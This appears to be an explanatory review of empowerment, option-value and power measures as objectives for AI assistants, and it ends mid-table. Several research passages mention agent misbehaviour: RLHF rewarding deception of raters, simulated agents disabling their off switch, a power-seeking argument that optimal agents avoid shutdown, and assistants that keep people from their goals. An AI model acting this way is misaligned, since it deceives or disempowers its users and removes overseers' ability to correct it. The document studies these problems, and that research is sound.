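# Empowerment and option value as objectives for AI assistants, and whether they suit language assistants

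## What is empowerment, and why would an assistant try to increase someone else's?

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it will later perceive. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a general drive for animals and robots, something an agent could try to increase when it has no particular task. Researchers have since built artificial assistants that try to increase the empowerment of the person they help. Such an assistant doesn't need to estimate what the person wants. It acts so that the person can bring about more outcomes, and the person chooses among them.

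The case for increasing a person's empowerment starts from the risk that an assistant will guess their goal wrong. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the example of a person facing four doors, A to D, which a robot operates. The person wants to go through C, but the robot infers B. In their simulations, the assistant could move blocks too heavy for the person, and when it guessed wrong, it sometimes left a block on the square the person was trying to reach. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence about the goal, so the two stayed stuck.

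### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

Most of this research describes the world as a Markov decision process. At each time step, an agent takes an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent receives a number called a reward at each step, and its task is to make the total as large as possible. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its original value. The discount factor therefore sets the horizon, which is how far into the future rewards still matter.

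Reinforcement learning methods find a good policy by trial and error, and they need a reward to do so. For an assistant, the reward that matters is the person's, which nobody can write down in full. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalized this problem as what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), where s is the state, a^H and a^R are the person's and the assistant's actions, and θ represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The assistant starts with a range of possible values for θ and updates its belief by watching what the person does, a process known as goal inference.

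An example from the same paper shows how this works and how it can fail. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person moves first and can make two items; the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and, beforehand, every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that expects people to act as if alone would conclude that θ is above one half, take the average, 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person. Fifty of each would have been worth 50. The person does better by making one of each, even though those two items are worth slightly less than two paperclips, provided the robot reads this as a sign of near indifference.

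How much an action reveals depends on what the person would have done had θ been different, so the assistant's belief rests on a model of the person's whole policy, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains. Du and colleagues point out that people do not always act in the roughly rational way such models assume, and that the goals the assistant considers may not include the true one. People may also not know their goals, or may change them.

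Assistance games are also hard to solve, but recent work has made progress. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), earlier studies mostly used small grids with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a house-building task in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals, and it significantly reduced the number of actions that human players needed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version in which the person's private information can change from round to round. An argument for empowerment that assumes goal inference is unworkable would therefore be out of date.

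The more common approach in practice is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's approval. People rate or compare the model's replies, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its replies score well. RLHF produced conversational models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a special case of the assistance game, in which the person's actions serve only to inform the assistant about the reward. Raters can be fooled into approving of unhelpful replies, as Laidlaw and colleagues observe, so RLHF may reward deception. In a full assistance game the reward depends on θ itself, so deceiving the person does not increase it. Scoring one reply at a time also gives the model little incentive to ask a clarifying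 question.

Unlike empowerment, both approaches depend on an estimate of what the person wants. In one, the estimate is a belief about θ, and in the other it is a learned predictor of ratings.

### Measuring control in bits

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) begin their survey, also titled *Empowerment*, by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open and without working out how their lives would differ, because they value being prepared. Klyubin and colleagues found the same pattern in sugar around a bacterium, social status among chimpanzees and money in a bank account. Each gives an agent more possible futures. They also cite the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players began to consider mobility, the number of moves open to them.

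Counting available actions is a crude measure, though. Two actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. Information theory deals with both complications. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable X before anyone observes it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, four equally likely outcomes have two bits, and a certain outcome has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. The difference is the mutual information,

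$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X),$$

which is how many bits knowing X tells you about Y. Now let X be a signal that someone sends down a noisy line and Y the signal that arrives. How much gets through depends on the line and also on which signals the sender chooses to send. The channel capacity is the mutual information under the best possible choice, the maximum of I(X;Y) over all distributions p(x).

Klyubin and colleagues treated the agent's actions as the signal sent and its later perceptions as the signal received. Their definition is

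$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n; S_{t+n}),$$

where A is a sequence of n actions starting at time t and S is what the agent's sensors register n steps later. The number n is the horizon. They insisted on the agent's own sensors: a neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive any effect of it, that control adds nothing to your empowerment. Work on assistants usually puts the state of the environment in place of the sensor reading, which gives the definition in general use: empowerment is the largest mutual information possible between an agent's actions and the later state, over all ways of choosing those actions.

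A person in a hallway with four doors to four different rooms has a one-step empowerment of log2 4, or 2 bits. Each action has one certain outcome, so H(S|A) is zero, and the maximum comes from reaching each room equally often. In any world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable reachable states. If two of the doors lead to the same room, the person's empowerment falls to log2 3, about 1.58 bits. Using all four doors equally often would give only 1.5 bits, because the person would enter the shared room half the time. The same reasoning applies to the robot in the example by Du and colleagues. Door D leads to the same place as C, and door A is too small for the person, so opening B and C lets the person reach every place that opening all four would.

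Empowerment is lower when chance affects the results of actions. Suppose a person has a two-way choice that takes effect correctly 90% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. If the choice always worked, empowerment would be 1 bit. The errors leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the result, so empowerment is about 0.53 bits. With errors half the time, it would be zero, because the person's choice would have no effect on the odds of either result. For more complicated cases, a standard procedure called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best distribution of actions by repeated adjustment.

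Empowerment reflects more of an agent's surroundings when it is measured over a longer horizon. In a grid where an agent can step in four directions or stay put, there are 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. On open ground, these lead to only 61 different squares, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. At the closed end of a corridor one square wide, they lead to only six squares, and its empowerment is about 2.6 bits.

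Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, regardless of what it then does. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives the example of an agent near a cliff. Being able to jump adds a possible outcome, so empowerment may be high near the edge. Actually jumping would reduce the agent's options, because it would end up broken or facing a long climb, so an agent that moves towards high empowerment stays at the top. If its footing is unreliable, empowerment is higher a little way back from the edge.

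A later variant gives up this emphasis on potential. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which estimates the quantity with a contrastive learning method, defines effective empowerment as

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here π_H and π_R are the policies of the person and the assistant, a^H is the person's action, and s^+ is the state at a randomly drawn later moment. Near moments are more likely to be drawn than distant ones, and at γ = 0.9 the moment is about ten steps ahead on average. The sum counts bits over the whole interaction, so an assistant can score higher by helping the person through a position where their actions have little influence to one where they have more.

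The formula takes the mutual information for the way the person actually behaves, with no maximum over their actions. This is practical, because a system can record what people do but has no samples of what a more capable version of them would do. Effective empowerment can differ widely from empowerment. If someone in the four-door hallway goes to the kitchen nine times in ten and otherwise picks evenly among the other rooms, their empowerment is 2 bits, but their one-step effective empowerment is about 0.63 bits. Someone who always goes to the kitchen has zero effective empowerment, although every door still opens. The 2024 paper describes the dependence on behaviour as an advantage, because it directs help towards states that people do try to reach. That dependence also makes a settled habit look the same as a lack of control. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025)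 applies effective empowerment to a model's own actions to measure how capable the model is.

### From an agent's own empowerment to another's

Under these formulas, one agent can maximise another agent's options. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, applied this idea to video game companions, the computer-controlled characters who accompany a player. Programmers usually script such characters, and the scripts fail in situations nobody foresaw. The researchers wanted a companion that would keep the player in the game, support the player without getting in the way, and preserve itself so it could go on helping.

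Their companion picks the action with the highest expected value of a weighted sum: 0.5 times the player's empowerment, 0.2 times its own, and 0.3 times transfer empowerment. Transfer empowerment is the channel capacity from the companion's actions to the player's senses. They tried it in a simple dungeon game with a horizon of two actions. A dead player has zero empowerment, so shooting an enemy who threatens the player scores well, even though the program has no rule about protection. Standing directly in the player's path scores badly because it takes away some of the player's moves. If the companion maximized only its own empowerment, it would avoid narrow corridors, where it has fewer options, and lose the player. The transfer term makes it follow. When enemies threatened both at once, the companion dodged first if the player would lose only some health, and sacrificed itself if the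 player was about to die.

At first the companion edged away from the player, because its calculation treated the player as equally likely to shoot it or make any other move. The researchers had to exclude that possibility by hand. The companion also left a healthy player undefended until the player could die within the two steps it looked ahead, so they changed the game to make a character's actions fail more often as its health dropped. They chose the weights by trial and error. The evidence is the researchers' own observations of a few purpose-built scenes, and they didn't measure how human players fared. It shows that such a sum can produce helpful-looking behaviour, at least in a world small enough to simulate exhaustively.

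Salge and Polani applied the idea to robots. They compared it with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to prevent harm to humans, obey them and protect itself, in that order. They objected that a robot following the laws would have to understand words such as "harm", which human lawyers still argue over. They proposed replacing the first law with maximising the person's empowerment, and the third with maximising the robot's own. In one simulation, a laser barrier blocks a person but does not damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets the person pass, but only when the person is close enough to the barrier to use the gap.

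For obedience, they used transfer empowerment in the opposite direction. The game companion had maximised its influence over the player, whereas a robot should maximise the person's influence over the robot. Control over a shared part of the world is limited, so a robot that seeks influence over people has an incentive to take control away from them. A robot that responds reliably to a person's movements scores well on the reversed measure, and the person can learn to direct it by gesture.

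Salge and Polani did not offer this as a complete ethics. The robot must recognise the person and have a workable model of what the person can do and perceive, and the abilities it protects depend on which of the person's senses the model includes. The horizon is a more serious limit. A robot that looks a few seconds ahead may stop a bullet or prevent a fall, but it will also resist any restriction that reduces a person's options now and brings benefits years later, as environmental laws do. Salge and Polani conjectured that with a long enough horizon, maximising the person's empowerment would be enough by itself, since a person with a working, responsive robot has more options than one without. Their simulations did not test this. Du and colleagues later kept only the term for the person's empowerment, added it to an ordinary reward, and tested the result with human users.

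Salge and Polani chose empowerment partly so that robots would not need to understand language, so its appeal to people who build language assistants is slightly unexpected. Ellis and colleagues value it because it could provide a training signal from text that people have already written, without ratings or inferred goals. They also value it because it favours an assistant that does the predictable work and stops where the person has a real decision to make. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how far assistants support their users' agency, also relates the idea to teaching, since a student who is guided through a problem without being given the answer may be able to do more afterwards.

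## How do measures of option value differ from empowerment?

Empowerment measures what a person can bring about, regardless of what those outcomes are worth to them. Economists instead asked how much someone should give up to keep alternatives open. In their work, an option has value because the person's needs or knowledge may change before they have to choose. Several measures in AI research fall between these two ideas.

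### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects with uncertain environmental costs, such as building on a stretch of wild land. The building is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how much the land would be worth if left alone. They showed that this uncertainty can reduce the net benefit of going ahead, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk, because waiting may bring information that would change the decision.

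A small example shows where the value comes from. Plans A and B each pay 10 in one of two equally likely conditions and 0 in the other, and whichever condition holds, exactly one of them pays. Someone who commits to either plan now can expect 5. Someone who keeps both open until they know the condition will pick the plan that pays, and gets 10. If they will never learn the condition, they will have to guess later just as they would guess now, so waiting adds nothing. With u(p, c) for the payoff of plan p in condition c, the two cases differ only in the order of averaging and choosing:

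$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\max_p u(p,c)\big] = 10, \qquad \max_p \mathbb{E}_c\big[u(p,c)\big] = 5.$$

Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, expresses Arrow and Fisher's result as a threshold for building now. If building looks worthwhile on average in the later period, someone who ignores the chance to learn would build now for any immediate gain, but someone who expects to learn should do so only if that gain exceeds αq(P − D). Here q is the probability that the land turns out to be worth more unbuilt, P is its unbuilt value in that case, D is its value once built, and α discounts the later period. The threshold is the expected loss from being unable to reverse the decision. For plans A and B, with no discounting, it is half of 10, so committing early makes sense only if the immediate gain is more than 5.

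Economists call this quantity quasi-option value, because "option value" already had another meaning in environmental economics. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) also distinguishes it from the option value used in investment theory. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cautions that its size is an empirical question. In one study of Costa Rican forests, uncertainty justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world.

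Empowerment differs from option value in the case of plans A and B. If the state records which plan the person carries out, they can bring about two distinct states, so their empowerment is 1 bit. It is 1 bit whether or not they will learn the condition, and it would still be 1 bit if the plans paid ten million. If the state recorded only the money received, empowerment would depend on whether the person learns the condition. It would be zero for an uninformed person, who has no influence over whether they are paid, and 1 bit for an informed person, again regardless of the amount.

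Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, dealt with uncertainty about a person's own tastes. He considered people who choose a menu now and an item from it later, and who find any menu at least as good as a smaller one contained in it. This excludes people who would pay to have a temptation removed. Someone sure of their future tastes would value a menu only for its best item, so merging two menus would never produce something better than both. Kreps allowed for people who do strictly prefer the merged menu, and showed that they can be described as if they were uncertain about what they will want:

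$$V(M) = \sum_s \max_{x \in M} u(x,s),$$

where M is the menu and s stands for a possible future taste. The maximum is inside the sum, as in the case where the person learns the condition before choosing a plan. An assistant that doesn't know what a person will want could score their situation in this way, provided it had some set of possible tastes to average over.

### Penalising an agent for closing off options

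AI researchers first used such measures to limit damage. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to penalize it for breaking a vase in its path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward r at each step, so the agent receives r − β·d(s; s′), where d measures how far the current state s departs from a baseline state s′ and β sets the weight of the penalty. A large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty, so a robot can still break eggs to make an omelette.

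Their measure starts from how easily an agent can get from a state x to a state y:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where N is the number of steps the journey takes under policy π. With γ_r at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has zero. Relative reachability is then the average loss over all states in the set S:

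$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S}\max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\,0\big).$$

Relative reachability penalises an agent for making states less reachable, and making other states more reachable does not reduce the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising a loss of empowerment instead, but empowerment does not measure which states an agent has lost. Suppose there are four states and the agent can reach the first three. It then takes an action that makes the third unreachable and the fourth reachable. Empowerment is log₂ 3 before and after, while relative reachability, without discounting, gives a penalty of ¼.

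The choice of baseline mattered as much as the measure. In one small grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because once the person had eaten it, the agent could no longer reach any state in which the sushi was intact. An agent that protects options can therefore prevent a person from using them. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. When the baseline was a world where the agent had done nothing from the start, it collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to be smashed. Neither problem arose when the agent compared the effects of each action with those of doing nothing for that one step.

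Being able to reach a state is a narrow idea of value, so Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward of type i that the agent could collect if it took action a now and then acted as well as possible. With a₀ for doing nothing, and positive rewards, the agent maximises

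$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}.$$

The penalty is large when an action changes how well the agent could pursue other aims. These aims need not be ones the designer cares about. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), agents were cautious and still did their tasks even when the penalty used randomly generated reward functions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method from rewards to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ during use, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

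Attainable utility preservation penalises increases in an agent's options as well as decreases. Krakovna and colleagues showed why this matters in tests where an agent could disable its off switch. They compared the agent's actions with having done nothing all along. Agents penalised only for decreases disabled the switch, because staying on gave them more options than doing nothing would have. Agents penalised for any change left it alone. However, an agent penalised for every change may also avoid improvements that people would welcome.

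Neither penalty gives an agent a reason to help. Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that both measure the agent's own abilities rather than a person's, and they propose a hybrid of the two based on human goals. With the one-step baseline, an agent that does nothing gets the best possible score, a penalty of zero. To turn either measure into a reward for assistance, a designer would have to calculate it from the person's position and give credit for increases.

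### Averaging over everything an agent might want

A related measure does give credit for having more options. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their formal version, which they write in capitals, is the average of how well an agent could do under many different reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

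D is a probability distribution over reward functions, and V*_R is the largest discounted total reward the agent could collect under reward function R. The formula leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can't affect. The fraction in front converts the total to a reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of ½. If it can choose between two states to stay in, its POWER is ⅔, the average of the larger of two random draws. With k states to choose from, it is k/(k + 1). A person in a hallway with four doors, each leading to a different room where they can stay, has a POWER of 0.8. If two of the doors lead to the same room, it is 0.75.

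POWER depends on which reward functions the distribution D includes, so it can reflect how much is at stake. Suppose a person can choose plan A or plan B, and D contains two equally likely reward functions, one that gives a reward of 10 per step for carrying out A and one that gives the same for B. POWER is 10 while both plans are open and 5 after the person commits to one. While both are open, it is 10 even if the person will never find out which plan is rewarded, because the formula uses the best policy for each reward function separately, as if the agent always knew which one applied.

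Turner and colleagues argue that POWER also avoids some odd results of empowerment. Empowerment with a horizon of n steps measures only how much actions can affect the state n steps later. For example, two people might be able to reach the same places by evening, but one can choose where to spend the afternoon and evening independently, while the other's afternoon location determines their evening one. Their empowerment over the day is the same, although the first person can satisfy more combinations of wishes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how much actions affect the whole path, rather than only its end, might fix this.

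Suppose the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, plus some more. Their main theorems show that, under certain further conditions, the action with more futures is optimal for most reward functions. An agent that has been shut down has only one future, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions when the agent maximizes long-run average reward. This is a warning about an AI system's own POWER, but it is also a reason to expect that keeping a person's options open will help them even when an assistant does not know their goal.

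The second use has limits. Turner and colleagues give an example where one action leads to a POWER of ¾ and another to ⅔, yet the action with less POWER is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. Keeping more options open only delays an agent that could have reached its best option by a shorter route. The definition of POWER also assumes that the agent acts optimally. Some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say you have the power to win the lottery. For agents with limited knowledge, Turner and colleagues therefore replace the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, three of five final states are easy to find, but reaching each of the other two requires choosing one particular action from an astronomically large number. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that knows how to reach only the first three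 has a POWER of ¾, and learning how to reach the other two raises it to ⅚.

### Rewarding an assistant for another agent's choices

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, used this argument to train assistants that receive no information about the goal of the agent they help. They give three estimates of how much choice a simulated person has in state s_t. Discrete choice is the number of different states the person may be in n steps later, given how they behave. Entropic choice also takes the probabilities into account:

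$$EC^n(s_t) = H(S_{t+n}\mid s_t).$$

Immediate choice is the entropy of the person's next action, H(π(a|s_t)). It equals entropic choice one step ahead if every action leads to a different state, and it takes much less computation. The assistant learns to maximise the discounted sum of one of these estimates.

An assistant could increase the variety of future states just by moving at random, because its own position is part of the state. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore hold the assistant's actions fixed when they calculate entropic choice, which removes the variety the assistant contributes.

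Entropic choice equals effective empowerment when each action has only one possible result, but the two can differ greatly when chance affects the results. The person whose two-way choice goes wrong half the time has zero empowerment, but their entropic choice is still 1 bit because both results remain equally likely. Entropic choice is more convenient to use, because an assistant can estimate the variety of someone's future states by watching them. Franzmeyer and colleagues argue that estimating another agent's empowerment requires knowing its possible actions and having a simulator to try them in.

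The first experiments used two small grid worlds. In one, the simulated person had to pass through a door to reach an apple, and the door stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. In the other, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end, so the assistant only had to keep out of the way. The person learned their route first, and then the assistant trained with horizons of 1, 3 or 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 or 0.7. With a long horizon and the higher discount factor, the assistant behaved well in both worlds. An assistant rewarded when the person got the apple always succeeded.

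Other settings produced failures. With a short horizon and a low discount factor, the assistant left the door shut, since opening it did not increase the person's choice soon enough to count. With a short horizon and the higher discount factor, it blocked the entrance to the dead end. The person could reach fewer states from inside, so the assistant preserved their choice by keeping them from what they wanted. Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran the method by Du and colleagues for comparison, and it too was sensitive to the horizon. Of the horizons from 1 to 12, it opened the door only at 2 to 5 and left the dead end clear only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both worlds. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspected that the cause was the method's approximation of empowerment, which mixes in the assistant's own empowerment.

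The larger tests used immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. Franzmeyer and colleagues first checked whether immediate choice rose with success. The simulated person's immediate choice was 19.1% of the maximum with a randomly acting partner and 55.3% with a cooperative one, while their normalised reward was 4.0% and 94.3% respectively. An assistant trained only to raise the person's immediate choice did about as well as one that shared the person's reward, and far better than one that acted randomly or one trained to explore as many states as possible.

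In a game of tag, three assistants tried to protect a simulated person from three pursuers. Assistants trained to increase the person's immediate choice learned to intercept the pursuers, and the pursuers caught the person less often than when the assistants trained on the person's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because immediate choice gives feedback at every step, while the person's reward changes mainly when someone catches them. The tag result therefore depends as much on how easy a signal is to learn from as on whether it measures the right thing.

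In a fourth test, which involved no movement around a map, an assistant handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of whom wanted only two of the kinds. Attempts to consume a resource failed 33.6% of the time when the assistant distributed resources at random, 8.1% when it knew the consumers' rewards, and between 7.1% and 8.2% when it used the different choice estimates. The differences between the informed assistant and those using choice estimates are small compared with the variation in the results, so the choice estimates matched the informed assistant but did not clearly beat it.

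These experiments support the idea in settings where having more choice and doing well usually go together. They involved no human participants, and in the foraging and tag games the researchers calculated immediate choice directly from the simulated person's policy, so the assistants did not have to learn about that agent by observing it. Immediate choice would also be a doubtful guide to a real person's situation. It measures the entropy of a person's next action, which may be much higher for someone who has no idea what to do than for someone who knows exactly what to do.

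### Reaching a place and deciding to go there

Measures based on reachable states can count outcomes that a person has no influence over, a flaw that appears only when someone else is also acting. A person outside a locked room who has the key can go in or stay out, so their empowerment is 1 bit. If a caretaker has the key instead and brings the person inside half the time, whatever the person does, the person may still end up in either place, so discrete choice is two and entropic choice is 1 bit. Holding the assistant's actions fixed doesn't change these values, because the randomness comes from the caretaker. If the caretaker decides afresh every hour, the person is certain to get in eventually, so the undiscounted reachability of the room is 1. But the person's empowerment is zero, because nothing they do affects whether they enter.

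In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a study of bystanders, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) argue that states may remain reachable only because other agents or outside forces provide the access. An assistant could steadily weaken the effect of someone's actions without closing off any state, and a measure of reachability would not change. In their example, a person's different actions lead to different states when the assistant acts at random, but all lead to one state once the assistant has learned its policy.

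They measure the loss with effective empowerment, which they illustrate with two people locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. They write that the person with the key has more effective empowerment, even if that person never chooses to leave. Their formula does not give that result, because a key that someone never uses adds nothing to effective empowerment, just as the unused doors added nothing for the person who always went to the kitchen. The key would increase empowerment only in Klyubin and colleagues' original sense.

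## What did the first experiments with simulated and real people show?

To the knowledge of Du and colleagues, their 2020 study was the first to put an empowerment-based assistant to successful use with real people. The assistant learns by trial and error from a reward with two parts:

$$R(s_a,s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the person. The original reward covers whatever a designer can specify without knowing the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions in the case of a robot. The last term is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and c_emp is its weight. Du and colleagues tried this reward in a simulated grid, where the person and the assistant move separately, and in a video game, where both steer the same spacecraft.

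### A fast substitute for empowerment

Empowerment was hard to calculate in the game because positions and speeds vary continuously and the assistant has to learn while someone is playing. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm does not scale to large worlds or long horizons, and Du and colleagues judged the other methods available at the time too slow for training with a person present.

Du and colleagues adapted a shortcut from *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014). The shortcut tries a sample of action sequences instead of all of them and counts the different states they lead to. This works in a world without chance, but the count is uninformative when positions are continuous, because almost every simulated run ends somewhere slightly different. Du and colleagues therefore used variance instead. From the current state, their program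 simulates N runs of T random actions each and returns the variance of the final states. In the game, N was 10 and the program looked only at the lander's final position.

This variance proxy is fast because it does not search for the best distribution of actions or estimate how likely each outcome is after each action, although it needs more computation as the number of possible actions grows. Unlike mutual information, it does not subtract H(S|A). Like entropic choice, it reflects the total spread of outcomes, so it counts spread caused by chance as if the person had caused it.

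Du and colleagues assume that noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the effects of actions. If so, more spread does mean more influence. Without that assumption, the proxy can rank situations in the wrong order. Suppose the final position is the sum of a part that depends on the actions, with variance σ_A², and random noise, with variance σ_N², both normally distributed. The proxy returns σ_A² + σ_N², while the mutual information is

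$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_N^2}\right).$$

On calm ground, with σ_A² = 4 and σ_N² = 1, the proxy returns 5 and the person's actions carry 1.16 bits. On an icy slope, with σ_A² = 1 and σ_N² = 8, the proxy returns 9 and the actions carry 0.08 bits. An assistant trained on the proxy would take the person to the slope. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, made the same point with the example of a powered wheelchair. A user who takes a pedestrian crossing almost always reaches the other side of the street, whereas crossing in the middle of traffic has many possible outcomes, so the proxy is higher for crossing in traffic.

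Variance also depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Two equally likely positions ten metres apart have a variance of 25 and represent one bit of choice. Eleven equally likely positions spaced a metre apart over the same ten metres have a variance of 10 but represent about 3.5 bits.

Du and colleagues checked the proxy against known empowerment values for a swinging pendulum. Both were highest when the pendulum was balanced upright and low when it had too little energy to swing over the top. The team left a rigorous study of the proxy to later work. Another reviewer doubted that a method so far from the original definition should count as an application of empowerment.

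### Freeing a person boxed in by blocks

In the grid experiment, a simulated person tried to head straight for a goal square but was trapped by blocks too heavy for them to move. The assistant could see the person and the blocks, but not the goal, and could push a block into any adjacent free space. In one version the person started in a corner behind two blocks, and in another they started in the centre with a block on each of the four sides. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

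For comparison, they built an assistant that kept a probability for each candidate goal and updated it after each of the person's moves. They gave it either two candidates or every square in the grid, and in some two-candidate trials they left out the true goal. The empowerment assistant sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. They also tested an assistant that knew the goal, to find the best possible result.

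| Assistant | Corner: success (mean steps) | Centre: success (mean steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Variance proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
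| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference was the better method when the list of goals was short and correct. It succeeded every time, and in the centre it took little more than half as many steps as empowerment. With a wrong or very long list, it failed in about half of the centre trials. The step counts leave out failed trials, which probably explains why goal inference looks fastest in the centre when it considered every square.

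The failures were deadlocks in which the assistant had left a block on the goal and the person waited beside it. An assistant that maximises empowerment has a reason to move that block whether or not it covers the goal, because it occupies a square the person could otherwise step onto. The proxy only approximates empowerment, and it occasionally led the assistant to block the goal too.

How much this counts against goal inference depends on the details of the experiment. The simulated person never gave up, tried another route or told the assistant where they were going. A better inference method could have learned from the waiting, since someone who stands still next to a block is quite likely to want the square underneath it. One reviewer asked exactly how the comparison method updated its probabilities, which the paper only outlines. The empowerment calculation includes the final positions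 of the blocks as well as the person's, although only the assistant can move blocks. It may therefore count variety that the assistant supplies as the person's empowerment, as Franzmeyer and colleagues later suspected.

### Sharing the controls of a lander

The test with people used Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard because the craft moves fast and responds sharply. Du and colleagues took their method of sharing control from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018). The assistant learns to estimate the long-run reward of each possible action. It rules out actions whose estimated reward is too far below the best one's, then carries out the remaining action closest to what the person asked for. In the 2018 study, all 12 participants landed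 more often and crashed less with the assistant than without it.

The assistant built by Du and colleagues could not see the flags, but it was rewarded partly for landing between them, and it could learn to infer the person's destination from a record of their last 20 actions. A reviewer pointed out that this already mixes goal inference with empowerment. The experiment therefore compared two assistants that could both infer the goal from the person's behaviour, only one of which also received a bonus for empowerment. Because the person and the assistant flew the same craft, the bonus measured how controllable the craft was and could not separate the person's influence from the assistant's.

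The first experiments used four simulated players. One did nothing, one repeated its previous action 85% of the time, one took a wrong action 30% of the time, and one steered sideways towards the flags but never fired the main engine. Even a simulated expert that could see the flags landed only 58.2% of the time.

| Simulated player | Alone | Assistant without empowerment term | Assistant with empowerment term |
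|---|---|---|---|
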